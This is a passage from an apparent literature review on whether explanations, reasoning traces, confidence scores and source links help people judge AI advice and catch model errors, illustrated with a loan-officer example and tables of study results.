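Measuring behaviour raises a different problem, because sensible advice can still turn out wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications with identical figures. The model gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. If we judge by the outcome, the officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although nothing distinguished the two applications. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, so that relying on the model is appropriate whenever the model is expected to outperform the person.

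The objection is serious for the loan officer in the running example. Most applicants with a 31% risk of default would repay, so judging by outcomes would count most of the refusals as mistakes. Refusing them could still be good policy if 31 defaults cost the bank more than 69 repaid loans earn. Acceptance rates can still fairly compare two displays over many cases, because luck affects both equally, but they are a poor way to grade an officer's single decision.

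Trust calibration assumes that someone can tell which outputs were correct. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that many real decisions have no correct answer. Their example is a hiker whose app correctly recommends the shorter path, but distance was the wrong criterion because that path has no shelter from a storm. The bank's choice of cut-off is a decision of this kind. The experiments below test only questions with known answers.

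### The pooled results

A meta-analysis combines many experiments by putting their results on a common scale, usually the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. On this scale, 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. It compared people who saw a model's advice with an explanation to unaided people (4,589 participants) and to people who saw the advice without an explanation (7,706 participants). Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanations.

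Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked whether a person with a model does better than either alone. They drew 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, later reanalysed the same results according to whether participants learned the correct answer after each case (outcome feedback).

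| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Haag: advice with explanations against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag: advice with explanations against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues: person with model against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues: person with model against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
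| Berger and colleagues: the same, with explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Berger and colleagues: the same, with explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

People benefit a good deal from advice but very little more from having it explained. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be less than one percentage point. An earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found no effect of explanations beyond that of the advice itself, though it covered only nine articles.

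Even the pooled effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in the studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduces the pooled effect to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero. The comparison with unaided people shows no such pattern, so the benefit of the advice itself looks reliable.

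The type of explanation made no clear difference. The pooled effect was 0.11 for methods that show the influence of each factor, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits its task matters more than its type. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure fit.

These results measure accuracy, so they can't show whether people got better at telling good advice from bad. As the worked example shows, accuracy can rise because users accept more of a good model's advice, even if they get worse at spotting its errors. An effect of 0.09 is compatible with a small gain in people's ability to tell good advice from bad, no change, or a loss.

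The negative figure from Vaccaro and colleagues depends heavily on who is better at the task. The combination did worse than the model alone when the model outperformed the person (−0.54), but better than either alone when the person outperformed the model (0.46). In one set of experiments they cite, the model was right 73% of the time on two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, so the model would have done better by itself. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the model.

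Showing explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference to these results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on such features. But Berger and colleagues' reanalysis found that, with explanations, the results were clearly negative when participants got no feedback and tended to be positive when they did. Without explanations, feedback made no difference. Feedback may help people learn which explanations tend to accompany errors.

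But the evidence for this is limited. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave feedback in any condition, only 24 results combined it with explanations, and no experiment compared the same task with and without feedback. Studies that gave feedback may also differ from the rest in other ways. Feedback is also much harder to provide at a bank than in an experiment, because a bank waits years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

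### Experiments that shaped the field

Early studies often paired people with a model that was much more accurate than they were. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study, people working alone detected fake reviews 51% of the time and the model 87% of the time. Explanations raised people's accuracy, but with such a gap, anything that persuades people to agree with the model will do that. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) pointed out that Lai and Tan's participants had become more willing to accept the model's predictions, correct or not.

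Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a task on which people and the model would do about equally well. In their first experiment, 72 online workers used eight facts from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained the workers and showed them how many people out of ten with each attribute earned that much, to bring their performance closer to the model's. Workers earned five cents for each right answer and lost two cents for each wrong one. Some also saw the model's confidence, given as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

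As intended, the confidence scores led people to rely on the model more when it was more likely to be right, but their final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think accuracy improves only if the person also has knowledge that the model lacks. If the same cases are difficult for both, low scores lead people to rely on their own judgement where it is weakest.

Their second experiment tested explanations that showed how much each attribute contributed to a prediction, and found no perceptible effect on trust calibration. In theory, these explanations should make users more cautious about uncertain predictions, because no attribute would dominate the list. The studies were small (the first had nine people in each of eight groups), so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

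Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a much larger test, with more than 1,500 participants. The tasks included judging whether reviews were positive and answering logic questions. People working with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone, which is rare in this literature. However, they did just as well when they saw only the model's confidence as when they also saw explanations. Explanations improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

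Explanations influenced people, but a well-written reason for a wrong answer persuaded them in much the same way as one for a right answer. Researchers then tried to make people think harder about the advice, or to make the advice easier to check.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt the habit of accepting advice at once. One design asked people to make their own decision before seeing the model's. People accepted wrong advice significantly less often with the forcing designs than when they were simply shown explanations. Participants liked the forcing designs less, which is another reason not to choose a display by user ratings.

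The benefit went mainly to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. An interface of this kind could therefore mainly help the officers who need it least. It isn't clear how general this is. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found no difference in accuracy between people high and low in need for cognition when they decided on loans with explanations. However, the interface in that study did not force anyone to think first.

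A user can accept wrong advice less often without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who has already committed to an answer may keep it whether it is right or wrong. Spillner and colleagues required everyone to give a first answer, and found that the longer people had spent on it, the less likely they were to switch when the model disagreed. In the worked example, such a user might go from accepting 17 wrong recommendations back to 10, but also from accepting 76 right ones back to 64. That would suit a bank for which accepting wrong advice is the costlier mistake.

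**Making advice easier to check.** Vasconcelos and co-authors (2023) used mazes to study the effort of checking advice. In the version of the task that Fok and Weld describe, a person has to decide whether a maze has a route to its exit. The model outputs "yes" or "no", and the explanation highlights the route. The person can then check a "yes" by tracing the highlighted route to see whether it crosses a wall, which without the explanation would require solving the maze.

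Suppose the model is wrong about 20 mazes in 100, and a person can check its advice either by solving the maze, which takes five minutes, or by tracing a route, which takes 15 seconds. Checking all 100 by solving them takes 500 minutes, or 25 minutes for each error found. Tracing takes 25 minutes, or a little over one minute per error. People who accept advice unchecked when they would have to solve the maze may have reasonably decided that checking isn't worth the time. On this view, a bank that wants officers to catch errors should make recommendations quicker to check before it tells officers to be more careful.

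### Newer experiments

Cau and Spano asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no model, and another saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. Four other groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation: similar applications, the weight of each factor, a rule, or counterfactual versions of the application. Beforehand, everyone practised on eight applications and learned the right answers. The model's advertised accuracy was 83%, but it was right on only about 63% of the test applications.

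The model's confidence had the strongest influence on whether people followed its predictions. High confidence multiplied the odds that they did by about 3.4, and many people followed high-confidence predictions that were wrong. No type of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy.

Counterfactuals came closest to helping people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Cau and Spano conclude from a follow-up analysis that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions. Their figures seem to fit better with counterfactuals helping people reject wrong predictions without much affecting whether they accepted correct ones, which would be a real improvement in telling good advice from bad. People had only two options, so answering accurately when the prediction was wrong meant rejecting it. In the statistical model, counterfactuals have a benefit of 0.87 (in log-odds)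 that appears to apply to those cases, and an adjustment of −0.84 almost removes it when the prediction is correct. However, each person saw only about three wrong predictions, so this is at best a reason to run a larger test. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than factor weights, so a bank that surveyed its officers might have dropped counterfactuals.

In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants often paid little attention to explanations. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the model's suggestion and its explanation. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. That case was the easiest in the set, and the model's suggestion matched everyone's first answer. In general, participants spent about half as long on the model's suggestion when it matched their own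 answer.

Longer explanations got more attention, but they didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. One study presented the same information as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. When the model disagreed with someone's first answer, the paragraph multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, and the bar chart by about 4.9. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read the paragraph switched 77% of the time when the model was right and 73% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The experienced group was better at telling right from wrong advice, but still rejected about half of the correct advice. The analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

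Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 participants to judge the prices of used cars with advice from a system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate predictions from the photographs and the specifications. The researchers expected the separate predictions to help most when the two differed, because the difference would prompt people to look more closely.

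Instead, people followed the advice more when they saw that the photographs and specifications agreed, and seeing that they disagreed had no effect. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Written explanations separately improved accuracy, but they also did so by making people follow the advice more often, which is enough to raise accuracy when the system is right three times out of four.

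The participants may have been reasonable to treat agreement as a good sign. Outside the laboratory, two sources that agree are often more reliable than two that conflict, and nobody had told the participants that this system was different. Their failure to use disagreement is harder to justify. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and telling users what the conflict implies about reliability. The loan officer might then see "The payment history and the income figures support different decisions; advice in such cases is wrong twice as often as usual", provided the bank has checked that this is true.

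Warning people about a model's weaknesses in advance had mixed results. Ventura and colleagues divided their 418 participants into five groups and gave each a different introduction to the skin lesion model. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could change the prediction a lot. Everyone then rated 15 predictions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that mattered most.

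The group that learned about the model's weaknesses differed from the group that saw no examples in how closely its ratings matched the model's performance, but only on some measures. For trust in individual predictions, the difference was significant against three of six performance benchmarks, and for estimates of accuracy, against four of six. General trust in the system, measured by questionnaire, showed no effect once the researchers controlled for how trusting people were to begin with. Good and bad examples of the model's work made hardly any difference.

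People's ratings also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, unsurprisingly, since they never learned which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of cases a person saw mattered far more than the introduction, and they interpret this as a sign that people noticed the model's actual performance. But the set explained only about 6% of the variation in people's trust ratings, compared with 31% of the variation in calibration. Calibration is the gap between a person's rating and the model's performance on that set, so it would vary from set to set even if everyone gave the same rating. Since participants rated predictions and never had to act on them, the study can't show whether the warning would have led anyone to reject more wrong advice.

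### Do explanations help only when people can check the answer?

Fok and Weld theorize that these results occur because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the recommendation. In their view, showing how the model reached its answer is not enough, and for a single decision it isn't necessary.

They contrast two explanations that both highlight a piece of text. In the first, a model asked where Albert Einstein was born answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that confirms it, so the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence alone. In the second, a model wrongly judges a film review to be positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but the reader has to read all of it to discover that the writer thought the film was terrible.

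Most explanations of predictions don't let people check whether a prediction is correct without doing the task themselves. A list of factors can show that the model relied on sensible ones, but sensible factors can still lead to a wrong answer. A list can also expose an obvious error, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Even then, the diagnosis might be correct, so the doctor still has to examine the scan from the beginning.

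Even a poor model can be useful when people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images correctly 80% of the time, helped by a model that is right only 10% of the time but whose right answers are easy to confirm. The person accepts those answers and sorts the remaining images alone, for an accuracy of 10% + (80% × 90%) = 82%. If the model's explanations instead persuaded the person to accept every answer, accuracy would fall to 10%.

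Their evidence is a table of 29 published tests. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the model's prediction, and people using the model did not outperform whichever was better alone, the people or the model. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and people using the model outperformed both. In the remaining three, which include both tasks from Bansal and colleagues, the explanation did not allow verification and people using the model outperformed both, but they also did so without the explanation.

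This fits the theory almost perfectly, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Knowing that an explanation had helped may have made them more likely to judge it checkable. The successes and failures also involved different tasks. Four of the five successes involved answering questions, mostly from a text, and the fifth involved mazes. The failures include many predictions about what a person earns or will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where no explanation could have settled the answer. So we can't use the table to separate the effect of a checkable explanation from the effect of a checkable task.

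Fok and Weld describe a better test, which keeps the task the same and changes only the explanation. A maze has three exits, and the model says which is nearest. They predict that showing the route to that exit would help little, because the user can't tell whether another exit is nearer. Showing the shortest route to each exit should help, because the user can compare them. They did not run the experiment. The maze also shows that a check can sometimes confirm a claim but not refute it. A valid route proves that an exit is reachable, but a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists.

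The theory convincingly explains why most factor lists have failed, but its claim that explanations help only when they let people verify a prediction is harder to defend. If Berger and colleagues are right about feedback, people can learn over many cases when to believe an explanation, even if they can't verify any single answer. The counterfactuals in the loan study may be another exception, since they show how a prediction would change, not whether it is correct. Neither result is firm enough to refute the theory, but both suggest ways an explanation could help with predictions that nobody can verify in advance.

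Under this theory, the loan officer can easily verify a refusal that follows from a fixed rule, such as the one about two missed payments, but not one based on a 31% risk of default, because no document in the file shows whether the applicant will repay. The officer can still verify the inputs, and an explanation that lists the payments the model counted makes it quicker to find one recorded by mistake. A theory based only on the final prediction undervalues this help, and so do most of the experiments, because participants usually get clean data and no file to compare it with.

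When nobody can verify the answer, a good confidence score may be more useful than an explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested several models that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. Each time this chance increased by ten points, people using the model gained about two more percentage points over the better of the person and the model alone.

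So the same display can help or mislead, depending on the model behind it. In the loan study, for example, participants followed confident predictions even when the predictions were wrong. A bank can use past loans to check how well its own model's confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones, but only the loans it granted.

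## Do visible reasoning and source links help users catch language model errors?

Language models seem able to give explanations that readers can check, unlike most factor lists. A reader can redo a sum in a reasoning trace, or open a link and compare the source with the answer. If Fok and Weld are right that an explanation helps when it lets people verify a recommendation, these displays should help people catch errors. But a language model can generate an equally fluent argument for a wrong answer, so these displays could also lead people to accept one.

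### Five displays for hard science problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow a solution but seldom produce one. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems in maths, physics and chemistry came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. About 25 people saw each of five displays:

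- the answer only
- the answer with the full reasoning trace
- the answer with a short summary of the trace, written by another model
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it is right, which a different model wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also written afterwards

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
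| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 0.54 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people a reasoning trace raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points compared with showing the answer only, and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who saw the trace were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw the two-sided display. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided display helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this conclusion about traces.

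The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 41.9% with traces and 47.3% with the answer only, so traces reduced it too. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the high answer-only figure to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer. That is probably true, but it also suggests that the trace gave them something to judge by.

Compared with the trace, the two-sided display mainly made people more reluctant to accept any answer. They rejected about seven more of every hundred right answers and accepted about seven fewer of every hundred wrong ones. That trade-off is reasonable when half the answers are wrong. But if the model were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, then over a thousand recommendations the two-sided display would lead them to reject 69 more right ones and catch only three or four more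 errors.

An example in the paper suggests why. The model had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of a half. Because the argument didn't establish whether the answer contained any of these mistakes, it would apply equally to right and wrong answers.

The samples are too small to rank the displays. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, and Palod and colleagues compared each display only with the two-sided one, so they did not test the trace against the answer-only display. In a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent, the trace's effect is between 2 and 28 points on acceptance of right answers, and between −4 and 34 points on discrimination between right and wrong answers. The trace may therefore not have helped users tell right answers from wrong ones.

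The two-sided display produced significantly higher accuracy than the answer alone (p = 0.032) and led people to accept significantly fewer wrong answers than the one-sided explanation did (p = 0.017). The other ten comparisons of accuracy and acceptance showed no significant difference. Even if the displays had identical effects, twelve independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46% of the time.

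The effect of the displays also seemed to depend on what people already knew. Before seeing each answer, they said whether they could solve the problem. Among those who said they couldn't, accuracy was 47% with the answer only and between 51% and 59% with the other displays. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80% with the answer only and 64% with the trace. This second group was small, but a long trace could plausibly distract someone who already knows the answer.

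Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the traces helped them understand how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer. But the model that wrote the one-sided explanations was given only the question and the answer, so participants had mistaken a justification of the answer for an account of how DeepSeek R1 reached it.

People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful, but they judged correctly less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). A trace that makes little sense may therefore be a useful warning. Summaries, which most commercial products show, might remove that warning by tidying the trace up, but the difference between traces and summaries in this experiment is too small to confirm this.

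### Looking for a planted mistake

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) altered one step in some of GPT-5's reasoning traces and asked 50 people, recruited through announcements in university classes, to find the mistake. The traces averaged fewer than four steps and covered school arithmetic, factual questions that draw on several documents, and logic puzzles. Every original trace reached the right answer, so the final answers could not be used to tell which reasoning format was better.

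Each person saw the reasoning in six formats. A false alarm means reporting a mistake in an unaltered trace.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Found the altered step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority result of five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
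| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred formats that helped them less, but the preference is slight, since 13 people chose "plan, then solve" and 11 chose plain text. People also rated plain text the easiest to understand. They most often picked the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, and they did find 90.5% of the mistakes with it, although they also raised the most false alarms.

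Judging by the percentages, most cells probably contain only 20 to 26 judgements. If so, the false alarm rates for plain text and "plan, then solve" come from about two people and five people, respectively. The difference in finding the altered step is more convincing, at about 21 out of 22 against 12 out of 21. Part of that difference could still be due to where the researchers placed the mistakes, or to the wording and length of the traces, which varied with the format.

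Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Du and colleagues had found a related problem in language models, which struggle to identify the steps that matter by reading a trace. If an interface leaves users to find the key step themselves, they will probably choose different ones.

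Rewriting a model's reasoning to make it easier to check doesn't necessarily help users catch errors. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a version in which each step could be understood and verified on its own. The 80 participants, who worked on maths word problems, found the second version more useful and easier to use, but they were no better at judging whether the reasoning was correct and no more likely to correct it. The second version was also considerably longer, which may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps.

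### What is missing from the reasoning

Visible reasoning does not show what it leaves out, and *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that people miss omissions far more often than other flaws. The study used pictures of social situations, each with a short description and a model's reasoned verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was free of flaws, and the rest left out an important premise, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Each of the 800 participants saw one case and answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

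| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as people who had seen clean reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who spotted one trusted it less (1.99). People who agreed with the verdict also reported fewer errors. That could mean people stop checking once they like the conclusion, or that finding an error makes them reject it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't control who noticed the errors.

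Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models, appearing in roughly 56–68% of the samples. Some may not be serious, since people leave out steps that seem too obvious to state, and participants may have forgiven some omissions for that reason.

These participants could see both the picture and the description, so they could notice what the reasoning left out. A loan officer would have a harder task, because a fact missing from a lending assistant's reasoning may also be missing from the applicant's file.

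Software could search for omissions on the user's behalf, but Park and colleagues found that it has similar trouble. A model caught 31% of omissions when asked only whether there was an error, and 79% when the prompt described the types of error. It raised false alarms on 20% of clean reasoning with either prompt. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, it caught 90% but raised false alarms on 50% of clean reasoning. An officer warned about half of all sound explanations would soon ignore the warnings.

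### Source links and explanations compared

A link can lead the reader to information that the model left out or got wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared links with explanations in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight trivia questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The assistant's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

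| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3 points |

Discrimination starts out negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. The wrong answers therefore sounded more plausible than the right ones.

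Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, as with the traces in Palod and colleagues' study, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the reduction from links.

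Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered links. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and opened sources in about 64% of cases. Being watched may have encouraged them, so laboratory sessions with an observer probably overstate how often links lead people to check sources.

Opening a source helped only somewhat. When the model's answer was wrong, people who clicked a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links and 20% for those who had none. People who clicked therefore still agreed with 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. Clicking may not explain all of the difference, because participants chose whether to click and the more careful ones may have done better anyway. With broken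 or irrelevant links, the benefit could disappear or reverse.

Some people treated a link as evidence without following it. In comments, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because they lacked sources. This was a mistake in this experiment, since right and wrong answers had links equally often. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, also found that naming sources raised trust more than any other feature tested, though only for factual and technical questions. Their participants compared pairs of responses and did not always trust the better one more.

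An interface can also show the source text itself instead of a link. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared passages retrieved from a source document with a language model's explanation of the answer. Both let people check answers more efficiently without reducing their overall accuracy. But people who saw the explanation relied on the model more and missed errors as a result. They also trusted the model that produced the answer more, although they didn't rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the passages. This is probably because the explanation includes a verdict that people reading the passages have to reach themselves.

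An interface can also give people an alternative to agreeing or disagreeing. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), each claim came with the model's verdict, its certainty and two evidence documents, and participants could choose to "do more research" instead of accepting the verdict. They could then record whether they thought the model was wrong or they just needed more information. A similar button would let the loan officer distinguish "this refusal is mistaken" from "I can't tell from this file", which a plain override button does not.

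### When people grow suspicious but change little

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that breaks a model's answer and its source papers into single claims, then matches them. Users can see which claims in the answer have no support in the papers and which claims in the papers the answer leaves out.

Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used it to edit a 300-word draft, written by a language model, about papers on Mars exploration. They edited a second draft with an ordinary interface that linked each answer to passages in the papers. Their trust in the language model was lower after using PaperTrail, at 3.68 on a seven-point scale against 4.22 (p = 0.015). Their reliance on the drafts did not measurably change. Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated it approximately as:

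Reliance = 1 − (words changed ÷ words in the longer version)

It was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links (p = 0.313), so people kept about three quarters of the text either way.

This measure doesn't show whether people relied on the draft sensibly. Someone who checked every claim, found the draft sound and left it alone would score 1, the same as someone who never checked. A researcher who polished the style but kept a false claim would score lower than both. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people find errors even though it didn't lead to noticeably more rewriting.

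The study's setup also discouraged checking. The researchers suggested 20 minutes for each task, the system was slow, and over half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail significantly harder to use than the ordinary links. It gave them more to inspect, but on a small laptop its nested windows showed only a line or two at a time.

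In tests on two sets of scientific claims, PaperTrail's software found 62% and 88% of the claims on the reference lists, though the lower figure partly reflects errors in the list. PaperTrail can't report that an answer left out a claim if the software never found that claim in the paper, so an answer with no reported omissions may still be incomplete.

To find out whether something like PaperTrail helped its officers, a bank would have to plant known errors and count how many they corrected.

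### Marking the uncertain parts

A model could point users to the passages most likely to be wrong, which would take less time to check than the whole answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people made decisions with help from a language model that displayed uncertainty at one of three levels. Output-level displays gave one estimate for the whole answer, relation-level displays marked individual steps in the reasoning, and token-level displays marked words or fragments of words.

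Token-level marks made people agree with the model more often without making them better at detecting errors. Perhaps highlighting a few words makes it look as though somebody has already checked the rest. The two coarser displays lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

Relation-level marks also led people to click on fewer links, search the web less and report relying on the model more, although they agreed with it no more often. They seem to have used the model's estimate of its own reliability as a substitute for outside checking, which is safe only if the estimate is accurate.

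Wording can also make reasoning seem certain. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people correct or incorrect reasoning about factual claims, framed as certain, as uncertain or without any such cue. Correct reasoning and certainty cues both made people trust and follow the advice more. Participants said they wanted indicators of certainty to help them audit the output, but a model can write "it is clear that" whether or not its reasoning is correct.

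Park and colleagues varied the tone of their moral reasoning in the same way. People reported an error in 50% of cases with hedged wording, 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording. They conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, these rates seem to include cases where the reasoning had no errors, since people reported an error in an average of 58% of the flawed cases. Confident wording may therefore have made people less inclined to report errors, whether or not there were any. Agreement and trust hardly changed with tone.

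Sun and colleagues also compared showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay or only on request, and found that timing had no significant effect. This is one of the few direct tests of whether people benefit from having to ask for an explanation. With 68 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but it gives designers no reason to expect much from progressive disclosure alone.

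### Why the results differ

People's ratings of a display were a poor guide to whether it helped them catch errors, as was also the case with explanations of predictions. Most of the studies also suggest that people are more willing to accept an answer when it comes with reasons. They disagree on whether this effect is as strong for wrong answers as for right ones, which several differences between the experiments could explain.

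The tasks differed in how much readers could check for themselves. The participants who found 95.5% of altered steps were reading three or four lines of school arithmetic or simple logic. The science problems came from a competitive entrance exam, and few participants knew the answers at once, so they could tell from a trace whether the steps looked orderly but seldom whether each was valid. In the trivia experiment, most of the wrong explanations were internally consistent, so readers who didn't know the facts had little to check them against without a link to an outside source.

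Three of the wrong explanations in the trivia experiment contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. People still accepted these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong explanations without a contradiction. In the moral scenarios, 69% of people reported a contradiction when asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that people can find many errors they would not look for unprompted.

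Users can find a contradiction by reading the answer and an invented detail by comparing the answer with its source, but they can find an omission only if they know what should have been there. Most of the displays tested in these studies help with contradictions and invented details. The exception is PaperTrail, which also addresses omissions, but the experiment did not measure how many omissions its users caught.

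Half the answers were wrong in the science and trivia experiments, and participants in the science experiment earned money for every correct judgement. Both gave people a reason to stay alert. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions of this kind. An officer who sees one wrong recommendation in twenty may well stop opening the links, and the remaining errors could be harder to spot than the ones in these experiments.

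These results support designing a lending assistant to show the payment record itself next to the sentence that relies on it. The officer could then catch a wrong date without clicking or trusting the model's account. To catch an omission, the officer would need a list of the documents the assistant did not open, which the software can compile from its log of tool calls without asking the model.

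## What happens when professionals use explanation displays at work?

Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers or students, judging cases outside their own field with a few cents at stake. Doctors and social workers have training, can often examine the evidence themselves, and face the consequences of their decisions. These differences could make them better at catching a model's errors. Most of the evidence on professionals comes from doctors.

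### A biased model and a heatmap
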